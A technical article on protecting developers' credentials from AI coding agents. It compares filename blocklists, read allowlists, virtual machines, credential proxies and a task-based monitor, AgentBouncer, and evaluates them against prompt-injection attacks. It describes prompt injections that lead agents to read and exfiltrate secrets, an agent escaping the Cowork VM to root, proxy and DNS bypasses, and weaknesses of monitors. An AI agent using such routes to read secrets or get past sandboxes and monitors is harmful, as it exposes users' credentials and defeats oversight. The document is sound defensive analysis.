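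Blocking .env.example does more harm than blocking the other harmless file. The file is a template that shows which settings the project needs, without real values, and reading it would help an agent set up the project.

Researchers who study secret detection measure recall and precision. Recall is the share of all secrets that a method catches, here 4 of 10, or 40 percent. Precision is the share of its catches that really are secrets, here 4 of 6, or 67 percent. These percentages depend on which files the example contains, so they don't predict how well a list would work on a real computer.

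The same six patterns would block only two of the ten secrets if Dana used them as deny rules in Claude Code. Claude Code matches a bare name only below the current directory, so `credentials` doesn't cover ~/.aws/credentials, and `*.key` doesn't cover the server key in /etc. To block those files, Dana would have to write separate patterns that start from her home directory or the root of the disk. Similarly, Copilot exclusions set for a repository apply to that repository, while those set for an organisation can cover files anywhere on the disk.

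A professionally written list does no better on these files. *Cursor AI global ignore list* (2026), a post on a personal blog, explains fifteen patterns from Cursor's earlier defaults for environment files, keys and credentials. If they applied to the whole disk, they would also block four of Dana's ten secrets. They would block her SSH key, because one pattern covers every name in .ssh that starts with id_, but they would miss her AWS keys, because the pattern there is `credentials.json` and Amazon's file has no extension. They would also block both harmless files, and two further patterns would block certificates that are public anyway.

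### What a wider pattern costs

Dana can improve her list by adding patterns. The table shows what several additions would gain and what else they would block.

| Added pattern | Secret it catches | What else it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| `id_ed25519` | SSH key | almost nothing |
| `id_*` | SSH key | the public half of the key, and source files such as id_generator.py |
| `env.*` | env.local | source files such as env.py, which the database tool Alembic creates |
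| `*.tfstate` | terraform.tfstate | a record the agent may need when Dana asks why a server failed |
| `*_local.py` | settings_local.py | any other source file with that ending |
| `*.ipynb` | analysis.ipynb | every notebook |
| `*.json` | cloud key in Downloads | package.json and most other settings files |
| `~/Downloads/**` | cloud key in Downloads | every document Dana has saved there |

With `id_ed25519`, `env.*` and `*.tfstate`, the list blocks seven of the ten secrets with modest side effects. The last three are harder to block because they share their extensions or their directory with files the agent needs. Dana could block all ten by adding the exact names of those three, but only because she already knows where they are. That list would still miss `terraform.tfstate.backup`, the copy Terraform makes of the previous record.

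Blocking a whole directory often works better than blocking individual file names. A rule for everything in ~/.ssh covers keys of every type and name, including one that Dana named work-laptop, and an agent seldom has a reason to read anything there. The same approach fails for src/, because the secrets there are mixed in with code the agent needs to read.

Exceptions can restore access to some of the harmless files. In Claude Code, a deny pattern that starts with an exclamation mark exempts files from the deny patterns listed before it, so Dana can deny `.env.*` and then exempt `.env.example`. This works only for patterns relative to the current directory, so she can't make the exception if she writes the rule from the root of the disk to cover all her projects. She also can't exempt one file in a directory that another rule blocks as a whole.

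An example in the documentation for Kiro, an AI editor from AWS, also exempts .env.example. The example blocks .env, .env.local and .env.production individually, so it would not have blocked .env.example even without the exemption, and it does not block a file named .env.staging. Because the exemption, like the blocks, depends on the file's name, it ensures that the agent can read .env.example even if somebody pastes a real key into it to try it out.

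### New tools with new locations

A list becomes outdated whenever developers adopt a tool that stores its credentials somewhere new. MCP, for example, appeared in November 2024, so a blocklist written early that year could not have included MCP configuration files. Many MCP servers need an API key, and GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counts 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 still worked when the company tested them. Developers put keys directly into these files partly because many setup guides instruct them to.

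GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked secrets, so it benefits from reporting large numbers. Its counts of secrets on public GitHub are still useful evidence that a type of file often holds credentials, even if the exact totals depend on its detection rules.

Coding agents also store credentials in files of their own. Claude Code keeps the user's login session in ~/.claude.json, together with settings for MCP servers. According to GitHub's *Command-line commands*, the Copilot command-line tool normally keeps its login token in the operating system's credential store, but if it finds none, it writes the token to a plain-text file under ~/.copilot/. None of Dana's six patterns covers either file.

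A deny rule can contain the right name and still miss a file if it matches only directories. In *Claude Code can read your plaintext secrets*, jankovd describes a rule that blocked everything in directories named `secrets`. It missed the credentials of the deployment tool Kamal, which stores them in a file named `secrets`. jankovd had also listed Kamal's directory by its full path, but Claude Code still displayed the contents, because the rules applied to its Read tool and the model got the text another way.

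In the thread *env file question*, a Cursor user drafted a list of files for the product to block for everyone, including .env, .npmrc and apikey.txt. The user considered adding every file whose name starts with a dot, then concluded that such a list "easily gets superlong". The draft needlessly included id_rsa.pub, which is the public half of a key. It also missed the credential file of the PHP package manager Composer, listing it as composer.auth.json instead of auth.json.

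### Copies and backups

The best data on secrets stored on developers' own machines comes from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack in November 2025. The attackers spread malicious npm packages that searched each infected machine for secrets and published what they found on GitHub. GitGuardian analysed the stolen data from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places. At least 3,760 of the secrets still worked.

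On average, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including shell settings, build output, editor settings and tool caches. If Dana blocks only the file where a token officially belongs, perhaps seven copies remain in files with other names. The number of copies probably varies widely, since about 30 percent of the machines held more than ten secrets and 5 percent held more than 100.

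The sample is not typical of developers' laptops, because the malware reached only machines that installed the infected packages, and 59 percent of these were servers that build and test software automatically. The malware also found only what it searched for, and GitGuardian considers its figures conservative because the search did not reach the folders where agents store their memory. The more important gap for judging a blocklist is that GitGuardian doesn't report how many of the 294,842 places had names that a typical list would cover.

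Programs make many of these copies without telling the user. Claude Code, for example, automatically backs up its configuration files and keeps the five most recent backups of each, with a timestamp in each filename. A pattern for the exact name ~/.claude.json wouldn't match that file's backups. Saved transcripts of past sessions can contain copies too.

### Secrets in source code and build output

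Developers often write passwords and keys directly into code. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34 percent more than in 2024. Of the internal repositories that the company monitors, 32.2 percent contained at least one secret, compared with 5.6 percent of public ones. The internal repositories presumably belong to its customers, who may not be typical, but a higher rate in private code is plausible because people take less care when they expect nobody outside to look.

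Agents may add to the problem. GitGuardian reports that 3.2 percent of commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked a secret in 2025, about twice the 1.5 percent for all public commits. The figures are slightly inconsistent, since the monthly rate for Claude Code peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 3.1 percent, and a yearly average can't be higher than the highest month. By December the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, roughly the same as for people working alone. A commit also records only that Claude Code took part, not who supplied the secret.

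Build tools copy secrets from source code into other files. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) reports 194 different credentials in the built JavaScript files that 113 enterprise web applications send to every visitor's browser. Of these credentials, 54 were keys for one Microsoft service that manages access to APIs. A project's build directory usually contains a copy of such JavaScript files, under names like main.js that no credential blocklist would include.

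### Logs, Git history and environment variables

A list of forbidden names can miss a secret that remains in Git history after its file is deleted. Suppose Dana commits .env by mistake and deletes it the next day. Git keeps the old version in its storage under a name calculated from the contents, so a pattern for .env doesn't match it, and a Git command can still print the old text. HashiCorp's *The top 5 sources of secret sprawl and how attackers exploit them* adds that such a secret spreads to every clone, fork and backup of the repository.

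Programs also print credentials into logs when they report an error or record a request. *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* lists logs and memory dumps (copies of a program's memory saved after a crash) among the places where Trend Micro found credentials. An agent trying to fix a crash will read these files.

A list of forbidden filenames misses credentials stored in environment variables, which are not ordinary files. The Copilot command-line tool, for example, accepts its login token from any of three variables. Claude Code now asks the user before it runs the process-listing command `ps` in a form that could print other programs' variables, but a test script that prints its own settings would also expose variables.

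Many secrets are stored outside the project. In GitGuardian's data on companies, 28 percent of incidents in 2025 came entirely from chat, ticket and documentation services such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, and only 4 percent of secrets appeared both there and in code. An agent with an MCP server for Slack can read Slack messages without opening any file on Dana's disk.

### Searching the contents

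A harness could instead search each file's text for secrets before passing the text to the model. Scanners such as Gitleaks and TruffleHog do this for code repositories in two main ways. For credentials with a fixed format, a scanner uses a rule that describes the format exactly. Keys for the email service SendGrid, for example, consist of the letters SG, a dot, and two groups of 22 and 43 characters. For credentials without a known format, a scanner looks for strings that seem random, often near words such as "password".

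On Dana's twelve files, a scanner would probably find several secrets that her list misses. Private keys start with a recognisable line, so the scanner would catch the SSH key and the cloud key in Downloads whatever their names. It would also let the public certificate and the empty template through. But it might miss a database password in settings_local.py if the password is an ordinary word.

Rules for a specific service's credential format matched 55.4 percent of the secrets GitGuardian found in 2025, up from 46.3 percent the year before. The rest required general rules. Format rules also become outdated, much as lists of filenames do. GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI provider, in 2025, and observes that keys from new providers are more likely to get past GitHub's own scanner.

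A small error in a detection rule can make a scanner miss many credentials. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated artificial credentials from scanners' own rules and placed them in different surroundings, such as a quoted setting or a function call. A correct rule should find the credential in all of them. Mishra's own scanner, the main one tested, has 43 rules. It detected at least 99.76 percent of the credentials in ten kinds of surroundings, but only 52.33 percent when the credential ended in a hyphen.

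This happened because some rules ended with a marker that requires a word boundary, a place where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other character. There is no such boundary between a final hyphen and a closing quotation mark. Two rules expected a fixed number of characters, so they found nothing. Three others allowed different lengths, so they dropped the hyphen and reported an incomplete credential.

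The fall to 52 percent exaggerates the practical risk, because the test forced every credential to end in a hyphen. Mishra calculates that one in 64 tokens of one common type end that way, and that tokens of another type can't. Gitleaks had a separate fault that affected six of the nine types it could detect. It matched a credential only if one of a fixed set of characters followed it. TruffleHog had neither problem but recognised the fewest types.

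False alarms are just as hard to measure. Mishra ranked the three scanners by false alarms on artificial test files and again on 292,527 lines of real open-source code, and the order reversed. How she built the test files changed one tool's recall by 10 percentage points. With only ten credential types to compare, no difference in recall between the scanners was statistically significant, and Mishra declines to name a winner.

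Other published figures need similar care. *SecretSifter* (2026) tests a scanner on credentials from a single organisation. Its author warns that some detection rules were written with that organisation's credentials in mind, while the competing scanners received only six extra rules. As with Dana's ten out of ten, anyone who has seen the secrets can write patterns that catch them. The test set contains real credentials, so nobody else can obtain it to check the result.

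*Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) identifies only one public benchmark, CredData, which is drawn from public GitHub repositories. CredData labels each possible credential as true, false or unknown. The unknown label shows that even someone who reads the code can't always tell a live password from a placeholder. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) describes how OpenAI used CredData to test a model that finds private information, counting only the credentials labeled true as secrets.

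Some scanners reduce false alarms by trying each key to see whether it works. GitGuardian estimates that a company that acted only on confirmed keys would miss 46 percent of its critical secrets, because many, such as a password for an internal database, can't be tested from outside. Scanners may also depend on filenames. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) summarises a comparison which found that existing tools missed secrets partly because they skipped certain file types.

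Scanning for secrets can catch a key in an unexpected file, but every miss sends a secret to the model's provider, so scanning complements a list of forbidden names and doesn't replace it. It has to check command output as well as files, or a secret that a test prints will pass unchecked.

### Denying access by default

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued that a secure system should refuse access unless a rule permits it, because mistakes are then easier to notice. A user will complain if she can't open a file that somebody left off a list of permissions, but when somebody leaves a file off a list of prohibitions, everything keeps working and the gap may go unnoticed for years.

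If Dana's harness wrongly refuses .env.example, the agent reports an error and she can correct the list, but she sees no error if it allows env.local.

An allowlist can be broad or narrow, and the choice matters as much as the principle:

| Limit on Dana's agent | Secrets blocked | Harmless files blocked |
|---|---|---|
| List of six forbidden patterns | 4 of 10 | 2 of 2 |
| Only the project directory allowed | 4 of 10 | 0 of 2 |
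| Only the project directory allowed, plus the six patterns | 6 of 10 | 2 of 2 |
| Only `src/` and `tests/` allowed | 8 of 10 | 2 of 2 |

Allowing only the project directory blocks the four secrets elsewhere on the disk, whatever their names, and any that Dana later downloads outside the project. It doesn't block the six inside the project. A narrower allowlist blocks four of those six, but the agent then needs separate permission to read the README, the package settings and anything else at the top of the project. The other two secrets, in src/, remain readable under every option in the table because the agent's task is to work on the files there.

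Anthropic gives an example that comes close to the second option. It blocks sandboxed shell commands from reading the whole home directory except the project, which works because the rule with the narrower path applies. The server key in /etc would stay readable because it is outside the home directory.

There are still reasonable arguments for blocklists. Writing one takes a few minutes, and it works where no sandbox is available, as with Claude Code on native Windows. It also seldom interferes with normal work. Scripts can still open .env despite a deny rule, which is a gap in protection but also lets Dana's tests keep running. An allowlist that is too strict can block so many libraries and tools that she turns it off.

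The usual credential filenames are also the ones an agent is most likely to open by accident. A single pattern would have stopped the Codex agent that opened .env while exploring a project. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, mistakes by the model outnumber prompt injections. Course slides from UT Austin describe deny patterns for shell commands as "guardrails against accidents", and the description also fits a list of filenames. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* advises staff and students to deny any path the agent should never touch, and notes that users can't override such a rule if an administrator has set it.

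The defence fails if a developer mistakes the list for complete protection. One Cursor user, whose agent had been reading .env, had assumed it saw only the variable names, not their values. Someone who believes that may leave a production password in the project, whereas they might have moved it out if there were no list.

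## What protects credentials better than a list of names?

Four designs can protect credentials better than a list of names because they also cover files that nobody thought to list. A read allowlist lets the agent read only the directories a task needs, and a container or virtual machine holds only the project. A credential proxy keeps the real secret outside the sandbox and adds it to outgoing requests. A task-based monitor checks each access against what the user asked for. Researchers have tested such a monitor against 340 attacks. The evidence on the other designs comes mostly from product documentation and from flaws in particular products.

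| Design | Secrets it keeps from the agent | Main cost | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read allowlist | those outside the allowed directories | builds fail until the developer has found every directory they need | secrets in the allowed directories |
| Container or virtual machine | those on the host computer | a second copy of the toolchain | secrets in the project, and whatever else the host shares |
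| Credential proxy | those the proxy supplies | setup for each service | use of the credential during the session |
| Task-based monitor | those it refuses to open | extra time and model calls | accesses that look harmless |

### Denying the home directory and re-admitting the toolchain

A read allowlist can start from a rule that denies every read in the home directory, then make exceptions. A simplified version for a Python project might be:

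```
deny reads in   /home/dana
allow reads in  /home/dana/shop
allow reads in  /home/dana/.pyenv
allow reads in  /home/dana/.cache/pip
```

The exceptions cover Dana's project, her Python interpreters, and libraries that Python's package manager has already downloaded. System directories such as /usr stay readable. Seatbelt or bubblewrap can enforce such rules on every program a command starts, so none of them can read the cloud key in ~/Downloads, whatever the file is called.

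In the twelve-file example, allowing access only to the project directory blocked four of the ten secrets, and adding Dana's name patterns raised that to six. Allowing access only to src/ and tests/ blocked eight secrets but also both harmless files. These counts assume that her commands need nothing else from the home directory, which is rarely true.

If a virtual environment links to an interpreter in ~/.pyenv and the rules don't allow that directory, the tests fail immediately. Git reads Dana's name from ~/.gitconfig. npm reads the address of her company's package registry from ~/.npmrc, which also holds her token. A build usually stops at the first file it can't open, so she discovers the directories missing from the rules one failure at a time. The error message may report a missing library without mentioning the denied read.

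Some directories mix tools with secrets. Cargo, Rust's package manager, installs programs in ~/.cargo/bin and by default keeps the developer's publishing token in ~/.cargo/credentials.toml. If Dana restores access to all of ~/.cargo, she also exposes the token. She could allow only the subdirectories that hold programs and downloaded libraries, but she would have to know how Cargo arranges its files.

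After several failed builds, the quickest remedy is to allow the whole home directory. In the example, the allowlist then blocks only the server key in /etc, where it previously blocked four secrets. Adding the six name patterns brings the total back to four, as many as the patterns blocked on their own.

In its documentation for Claude's desktop app, Anthropic warns administrators against including the home folder in the list of folders that users may attach to a session. The home folder holds SSH keys and shell start-up files, and Claude can read every listed folder, even one marked read-only. If the list is empty, users can't attach any folders. The app checks the resolved path, so symbolic links and `..` don't lead out of a listed folder. The list doesn't limit shell commands in coding sessions, which only the sandbox confines.

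When a task needs a credential, a developer can keep the exception narrow by naming a single file. NVIDIA's example is a rule that allows reads of ~/.ssh/gitlab-key but of nothing else in that directory. Every program in the sandbox can then read the key, including a malicious library, so this suits a key that gives access to only one service.

### A virtual machine and its mounts

A container gives programs their own view of the file system but shares the host computer's kernel. A virtual machine has both its own file system and its own kernel. In both cases, the host shares chosen directories by mounting them inside. If Dana's host shares only /home/dana/shop, her SSH key is absent from the container or virtual machine where the agent works, so no rule is needed to block access to it.

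A container or virtual machine also reduces the toolchain problem because it has its own compilers and libraries, but Dana has to install and update them there, and her existing logins are missing. A Linux virtual machine on a Mac also can't build Mac applications. Either setup protects the same four secrets as an allowlist for the project, because the other six come in with the project directory.

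A 2026 flaw in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic desktop agent that works on folders the user connects, shows how much depends on which files are mounted. According to The Hacker News, Cowork ran its agent in a Linux virtual machine on the user's Mac, under an unprivileged account created for each session. Cowork mounted the Mac's entire disk in the virtual machine with write access, rather than just the connected folder. It relied on Linux account permissions to hide the rest of the disk from every account except root, the virtual machine's administrator account.

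The security company Accomplish AI connected one folder to Cowork and sent one short message. The agent then used a recently published Linux kernel flaw to gain root access. This let it read and write any file on the Mac that the logged-in user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials, and no permission prompt appeared. Accomplish AI named the problem SharedRoot and disclosed it on 23 July. It estimated that about 500,000 people were running local Cowork sessions on Macs.

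Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix. The next version of Cowork runs its agent in the cloud by default, which avoids the problem. People who choose local sessions remain exposed unless they harden the set-up themselves, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. The Hacker News also calls the flaw "patched", which doesn't fit its own account of Anthropic's response.

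A kernel update would have stopped this attack, but Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI argues that it would not have helped for long, because researchers regularly find similar flaws in the same part of Linux and working attacks follow within hours. His company recommends sharing only the connected folders, so an agent that becomes root gains nothing on the host beyond what the user already gave it. Its fallback is to mount the disk read-only, which would protect Dana's shell start-up files from changes but still let the agent read her keys.

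An ordinary inspection might not have revealed the mount, because it wasn't visible from the agent's account. A developer who wants to know what a virtual machine shares has to check from its administrator account or read the configuration on the host.

Even a narrow mount protects other files only if the program that implements it keeps requests inside the shared directory. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in small virtual machines and shares the project directory with them. On 15 September 2026, Docker announced that malicious code inside such a machine on macOS could access host files outside that directory, with the rights of the account running the machine. The Hacker News reports the flaw as CVE-2026-77179, rated critical.

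The host can also share the wrong directory if a link changes between sessions. Since version 0.54.0, Docker checks saved mounts when a sandbox starts and refuses any whose source now resolves to a different directory. The developer then has to remove the mount and add the intended directory again.

### A proxy that adds the credential

Neither an allowlist nor a virtual machine protects a secret in a directory that the agent needs. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a typical case, in which a developer asks the agent to connect the project to an online service and the agent reads .env to find out what the key is called. The agent needs only the key's name, but reading the file also puts the real key in the model's context, and the model may then copy it into a settings file, a test or a commit.

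A credential proxy lets the agent have the name without the value. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how this works in Docker Sandboxes:

1. Dana saves the key on the host, normally in the operating system's credential store.
2. Inside the sandbox, the variable that would hold the key contains a placeholder.
3. A program in the sandbox sends a request to the service with the placeholder in it.
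4. A proxy on the host intercepts the request, checks that it matches a service for which it may supply a key, and puts the real key in the request's header.
5. The proxy forwards the request to the service.

If the agent prints all its variables or a hostile library searches the sandbox's disk, it finds the placeholder. Dana still has to remove the old copies of the key from .env, her notebook and her logs, because the proxy doesn't protect secrets already in the project.

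SSH keys need a different mechanism, because a program proves it has such a key by signing a message with it. Developers often keep their keys in an SSH agent, a small background program that signs messages on request and is unrelated to coding agents. Docker Sandboxes can make the SSH agent available inside the sandbox, so commands there can log in to a server or sign a commit but can't read or copy the private key.

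The proxy hides the secret from the agent but doesn't restrict how the agent uses it. If a prompt injection makes the agent delete a repository, and Dana's token permits deletion, the proxy will still add the token to the request. But the attacker never gets a copy of the token, so they lose access when the session ends.

This design doesn't work for some secrets. Docker's proxy changes only the headers of encrypted web requests, so it can't supply the database password that Dana's tests use, which travels over a different protocol. Dana could give the tests a throwaway database with a password that gives access to nothing else. Simple replacement doesn't work for Amazon's cloud either, because its tools use the secret key to sign each request and don't send the key.

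Docker documents further gaps. A service may repeat the request's headers in an error message, which returns the key to the sandbox. For custom secrets, the proxy looks for the key in the reply and masks it, including in several common encodings, but Docker says this can't guarantee secrecy. A third-party configuration can turn off placeholders for one type of login, which lets the real token into the sandbox. On Linux machines without a credential store, Docker saves the keys in an ordinary file on the host, protected only by file permissions.

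### When the proxy sent keys to the wrong server

The proxy has all the keys and a network connection, so it must be strict about where it sends the keys. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found that Docker's proxy was not strict about this. The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, concerned kits, which are packages that configure an agent for Docker Sandboxes. Third parties can publish kits, and each kit declares which services it needs and which domains should receive the keys.

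IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report, gives the mechanism. When Dana approved a kit, Docker recorded the domains that could receive her key. On later runs, it checked only whether she had approved the service, such as Anthropic or GitHub, and ignored the domain. In simplified form, the faulty check and its repair were:

```
before 0.55.0:
    if the user approved this service:
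        add the key and send the request

since 0.55.0:
    if the user approved this domain
       for this type of credential:
        add the key and send the request
```

If somebody published a malicious kit update that changed the destination, the proxy would send the real key to the new address without requiring approval. The log recorded only that the proxy had allowed the connection, not that it had sent a key, so an administrator reviewing it later would have seen nothing unusual.

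The flaw affected versions 0.43.0 and later, until Docker released 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. PCQuest lists 13 services that shared the faulty code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Google. Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a test Anthropic key, and the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. PCQuest advises developers to update, review the kits they have approved, and replace any key that may have leaked.

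The virtual machine worked as intended. No code escaped from it, and code inside it could not read any file on the host. The mistake resembles the one Wiz found in prompts that named a link, since in both cases the user approved one destination and the program used another. Docker had stored the correct destination when Dana approved the kit.

A proxy can also let credentials into the sandbox through incoming requests. Daytona (2026), a company that runs sandboxes for AI agents, disclosed in April that a credential in these requests could reach the sandbox, where code could steal it. The credential carried the permissions of the account that had started the sandbox, which in practice included access to the organisation's other sandboxes. An attacker's use of it would have looked like normal activity in the audit log. Daytona changed its proxy to remove the header containing the credential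 before a request enters a sandbox, and had the fix running within five hours of the report.

### Short-lived and narrow tokens

The damage from a leaked token depends on how long it works and what it permits. To measure how fast attackers act, Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University hid AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic keys in 300 decoy Docker images (packaged copies of software) and published them on public registries. In the first round of 100 images, the median time before somebody used an AWS key was 51 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026). Bots used 93 percent of the keys within five minutes and all of them within 15.

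A token that expires after an hour would not have stopped these bots, but it would have protected against the later use seen in the same experiment. After short bursts of early tests, the OpenAI keys went unused for weeks. About a month after the last upload, somebody sent 143 requests with one key in less than a day and emptied the account. The researchers speculate that thieves check such keys, then sell them to others to use. An hour-long token would have expired by then, and so would any old copies in backups and transcripts on a developer's disk.

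In the second round, the researchers gave some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys restricted permissions. Nobody used the restricted keys for requests that consumed the account's balance. The researchers conclude that the bots can tell restricted keys from open ones. The result supports giving each token only the permissions its task requires. However, these attackers wanted free use of a model, so the result doesn't show that restrictions deter someone seeking source code.

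For Dana, such a token might let the agent read one repository and open pull requests there for one hour. If the agent misuses it or an attacker steals it, her other repositories are safe. The same token would limit what the agent could do through a credential proxy, which hides the token's value from the agent but still lets it use the token's permissions.

Docker's proxy can fetch a credential from a password manager or another program on the host when it needs one, and by default keeps it for 55 minutes. After that, the proxy looks for a new value, but only the service that issued the old credential can make it expire.

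### Judging each access by the task

A fixed rule treats a file access the same way whatever the task. If Dana asks the agent to add a directory to her shell's search path, the agent has good reason to write to ~/.bashrc, one of the shell's start-up files. If she asks it to update a README, the same write is suspicious. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a monitor that can treat the two cases differently.

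AgentBouncer uses seccomp to make Linux pause a program's system calls, which are its requests to the kernel, and pass them to a separate process. That process allows or refuses each call before it takes effect. A refused call fails with a permission error, but the rest of the command continues, and the agent later receives a note about the refusal. Network traffic goes through a proxy that applies the same procedure to each web request.

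Tasks without an attack required about 28,000 access decisions each on average, far too many for a language model to make. AgentBouncer therefore first checks for an earlier decision on the same access, then checks a profile of 60 standing permissions, such as running system programs and loading shared libraries. It also checks whether the model has already allowed access to everything in a directory that contains the file. These checks left only about eight decisions per task for the model, which Joos and Pradel call the arbiter.

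The arbiter receives the user's task, the agent's stated reason for the tool call, the call itself and the access in question. It doesn't receive tool output, which could contain an attacker's text. It judges whether the task needs the access and whether the access is safe. It refuses an unsafe access even if the task needs it, and allows a safe one that is clearly necessary. The less clearly the task needs the access, the more certain its safety must be.

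A monitor that pauses a system call to check its file path can create a check-to-use race. The path is in the program's own memory, so another part of the program may change it after the monitor reads it and before the kernel does. The monitor can avoid the race by opening the file itself and handing the program the open file.

### What the AgentBouncer tests measured

Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals, such as deleting a system file or sending data to an attacker's server, with real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test for coding agents. They delivered each goal in four ways: through text in the task description, a deceptive tool, a script already on the machine, or code in the repository that ran with the tests. This made 340 attacks. Both the agent (mini-swe-agent) and the arbiter used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

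| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules for tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool: a model classifies each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| AgentSentinel: a model reviews events after they happen | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% |
| AgentBouncer without the arbiter | 0% | 8.2% |

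AgentBouncer let 36 of the 340 attacks through. It had almost no effect on the agent's ordinary work, and only 0.25 percent of harmless tool calls failed because of it, but the average task took 108 seconds instead of 60 and cost an extra 0.36 US cents. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in both roles, the share of successful attacks fell to 7.7 percent.

Comparing AgentBouncer with AgentSentinel shows the value of blocking a harmful operation before the kernel carries it out. In one test, a tool presented as a way to check the agent's patch also deleted a file of group passwords. AgentSentinel detected the harmful deletion and stopped the program, but only after the file was gone. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, and the agent went on to solve the task.

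In the last row of the table, the agent failed mainly because it couldn't save its changes. Without the arbiter, AgentBouncer refused everything outside its 60 permissions, which did not include writing to the project. Any practical sandbox allows such writes, so a fixed allowlist that included them would probably have done much better. The result provides little evidence about allowlists that limit only reads.

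The 10.6 percent figure also needs care where credentials are concerned, because Joos and Pradel assume that the agent may read API keys and passwords and that the company running the model is trustworthy. They aim to stop secrets from reaching anyone else. Many of the successful attacks only read a possibly sensitive file. When an attack tried to post a configuration file to an outside server, AgentBouncer's arbiter allowed the read in three of the four variants but refused every upload, so it protected the data mainly by blocking network transfers.

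The arbiter can also make wrong decisions because it receives too little information. It received a program's request to write to ~/.bashrc but not the text to be written, and 5 of 20 such attacks succeeded. In another run, it allowed a harmless read and extended the permission to all of /sys, where Linux keeps kernel settings, so a later malicious read in that directory went through unchecked. Attacks that put text in the task description succeeded 14.1 percent of the time, compared with 7.1 percent for the others. The attackers wrote that text to persuade the agent, and text aimed at the arbiter might succeed more often.

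### Why read limits need network limits

Programs other than the agent can leak a stolen secret. In December 2025, the security researcher Ari Marzouk published more than 30 flaws in AI code editors and their add-ons under the name IDEsaster. The Hacker News reports that 24 received CVE numbers and that every product he tested was vulnerable. In one group of attacks, planted instructions led the agent to read a sensitive file and then write a new file in the project. When the editor processed the new file, one of its ordinary features made a web request containing the secret.

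In these attacks, the agent only read and wrote files, and the editor made the network request. A network limit on the agent's shell commands would not have blocked that request, so the limit has to apply to the editor too. Marzouk blames vendors for treating the editor's older features as safe because they had existed for years, although nobody had designed them with an autonomous agent in mind.

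A read limit would have stopped such an attack at the start if the secret lay outside the allowed directories. For a secret in the project, the network limit is the only barrier left, and it can have gaps too. Lutra Security's *Docker Sandboxes network egress allowlist bypass via unfiltered DNS resolution* (2026) describes one from June. Docker Sandboxes applied its list of approved sites to web requests but not to DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. Code in the sandbox could therefore send data out in the names it looked up.

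NVIDIA recommends restricting DNS to resolvers that the organisation trusts. This helps only if the resolver also refuses to look up unapproved names, because even a trustworthy resolver will forward an unfamiliar name to whoever owns the domain. Docker's sandbox passed DNS lookups to the host's normal resolver.

### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

NVIDIA's security team ranks its controls by the seriousness of the attacks they stop:

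| Control | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Allow connections only to known sites | required | keep stolen data in and attackers out |
| Block writes outside the workspace | required | prevent planted start-up files and programs |
| Block writes to configuration files everywhere | required | protect hooks and MCP settings, which often run outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the workspace | recommended | hide credentials and details of the machine |
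| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts, if possible under a separate account | recommended | cover hooks, MCP servers and editor features |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | recommended | contain attacks on the kernel |
| Ask the user about every exception, each time | recommended | prevent an old approval from covering a new action |
| Supply secrets by injection | recommended | keep them out of the agent's environment |
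| Clean up or replace sandboxes regularly | recommended | stop code and secrets from accumulating |

In its advice on exceptions, NVIDIA considers it inadequate to approve an action once and then allow it many times. That practice let an old approval cover a new destination in the Docker flaw. But a coding agent may call its model hundreds of times in a session, and nobody would read a prompt for each call. For these calls, checking the exact domain is a more realistic safeguard than repeated approval.

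NVIDIA combines lists of permitted and forbidden files in tiers. First, a company-wide blocklist covers critical files outside the workspace, and neither a user's settings nor a click on "approve" can override it. Second, the agent can read and write freely inside the workspace but can never change configuration files. The third tier allows specific exceptions, such as the single GitLab key. The harness refuses everything else unless the user approves each case. The blocklist is useful because it stops a tired user from approving a read of ~/.ssh, while the default refusal covers files that nobody listed.

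These tiers allow reads inside the workspace, although NVIDIA names .env files with API tokens among the things an attacker would look for there. That leaves six of Dana's ten secrets readable. NVIDIA only recommends secret injection, but for a project that still contains live keys, it deserves the same priority as the network limit, since it can remove a key that the read rules would leave readable.
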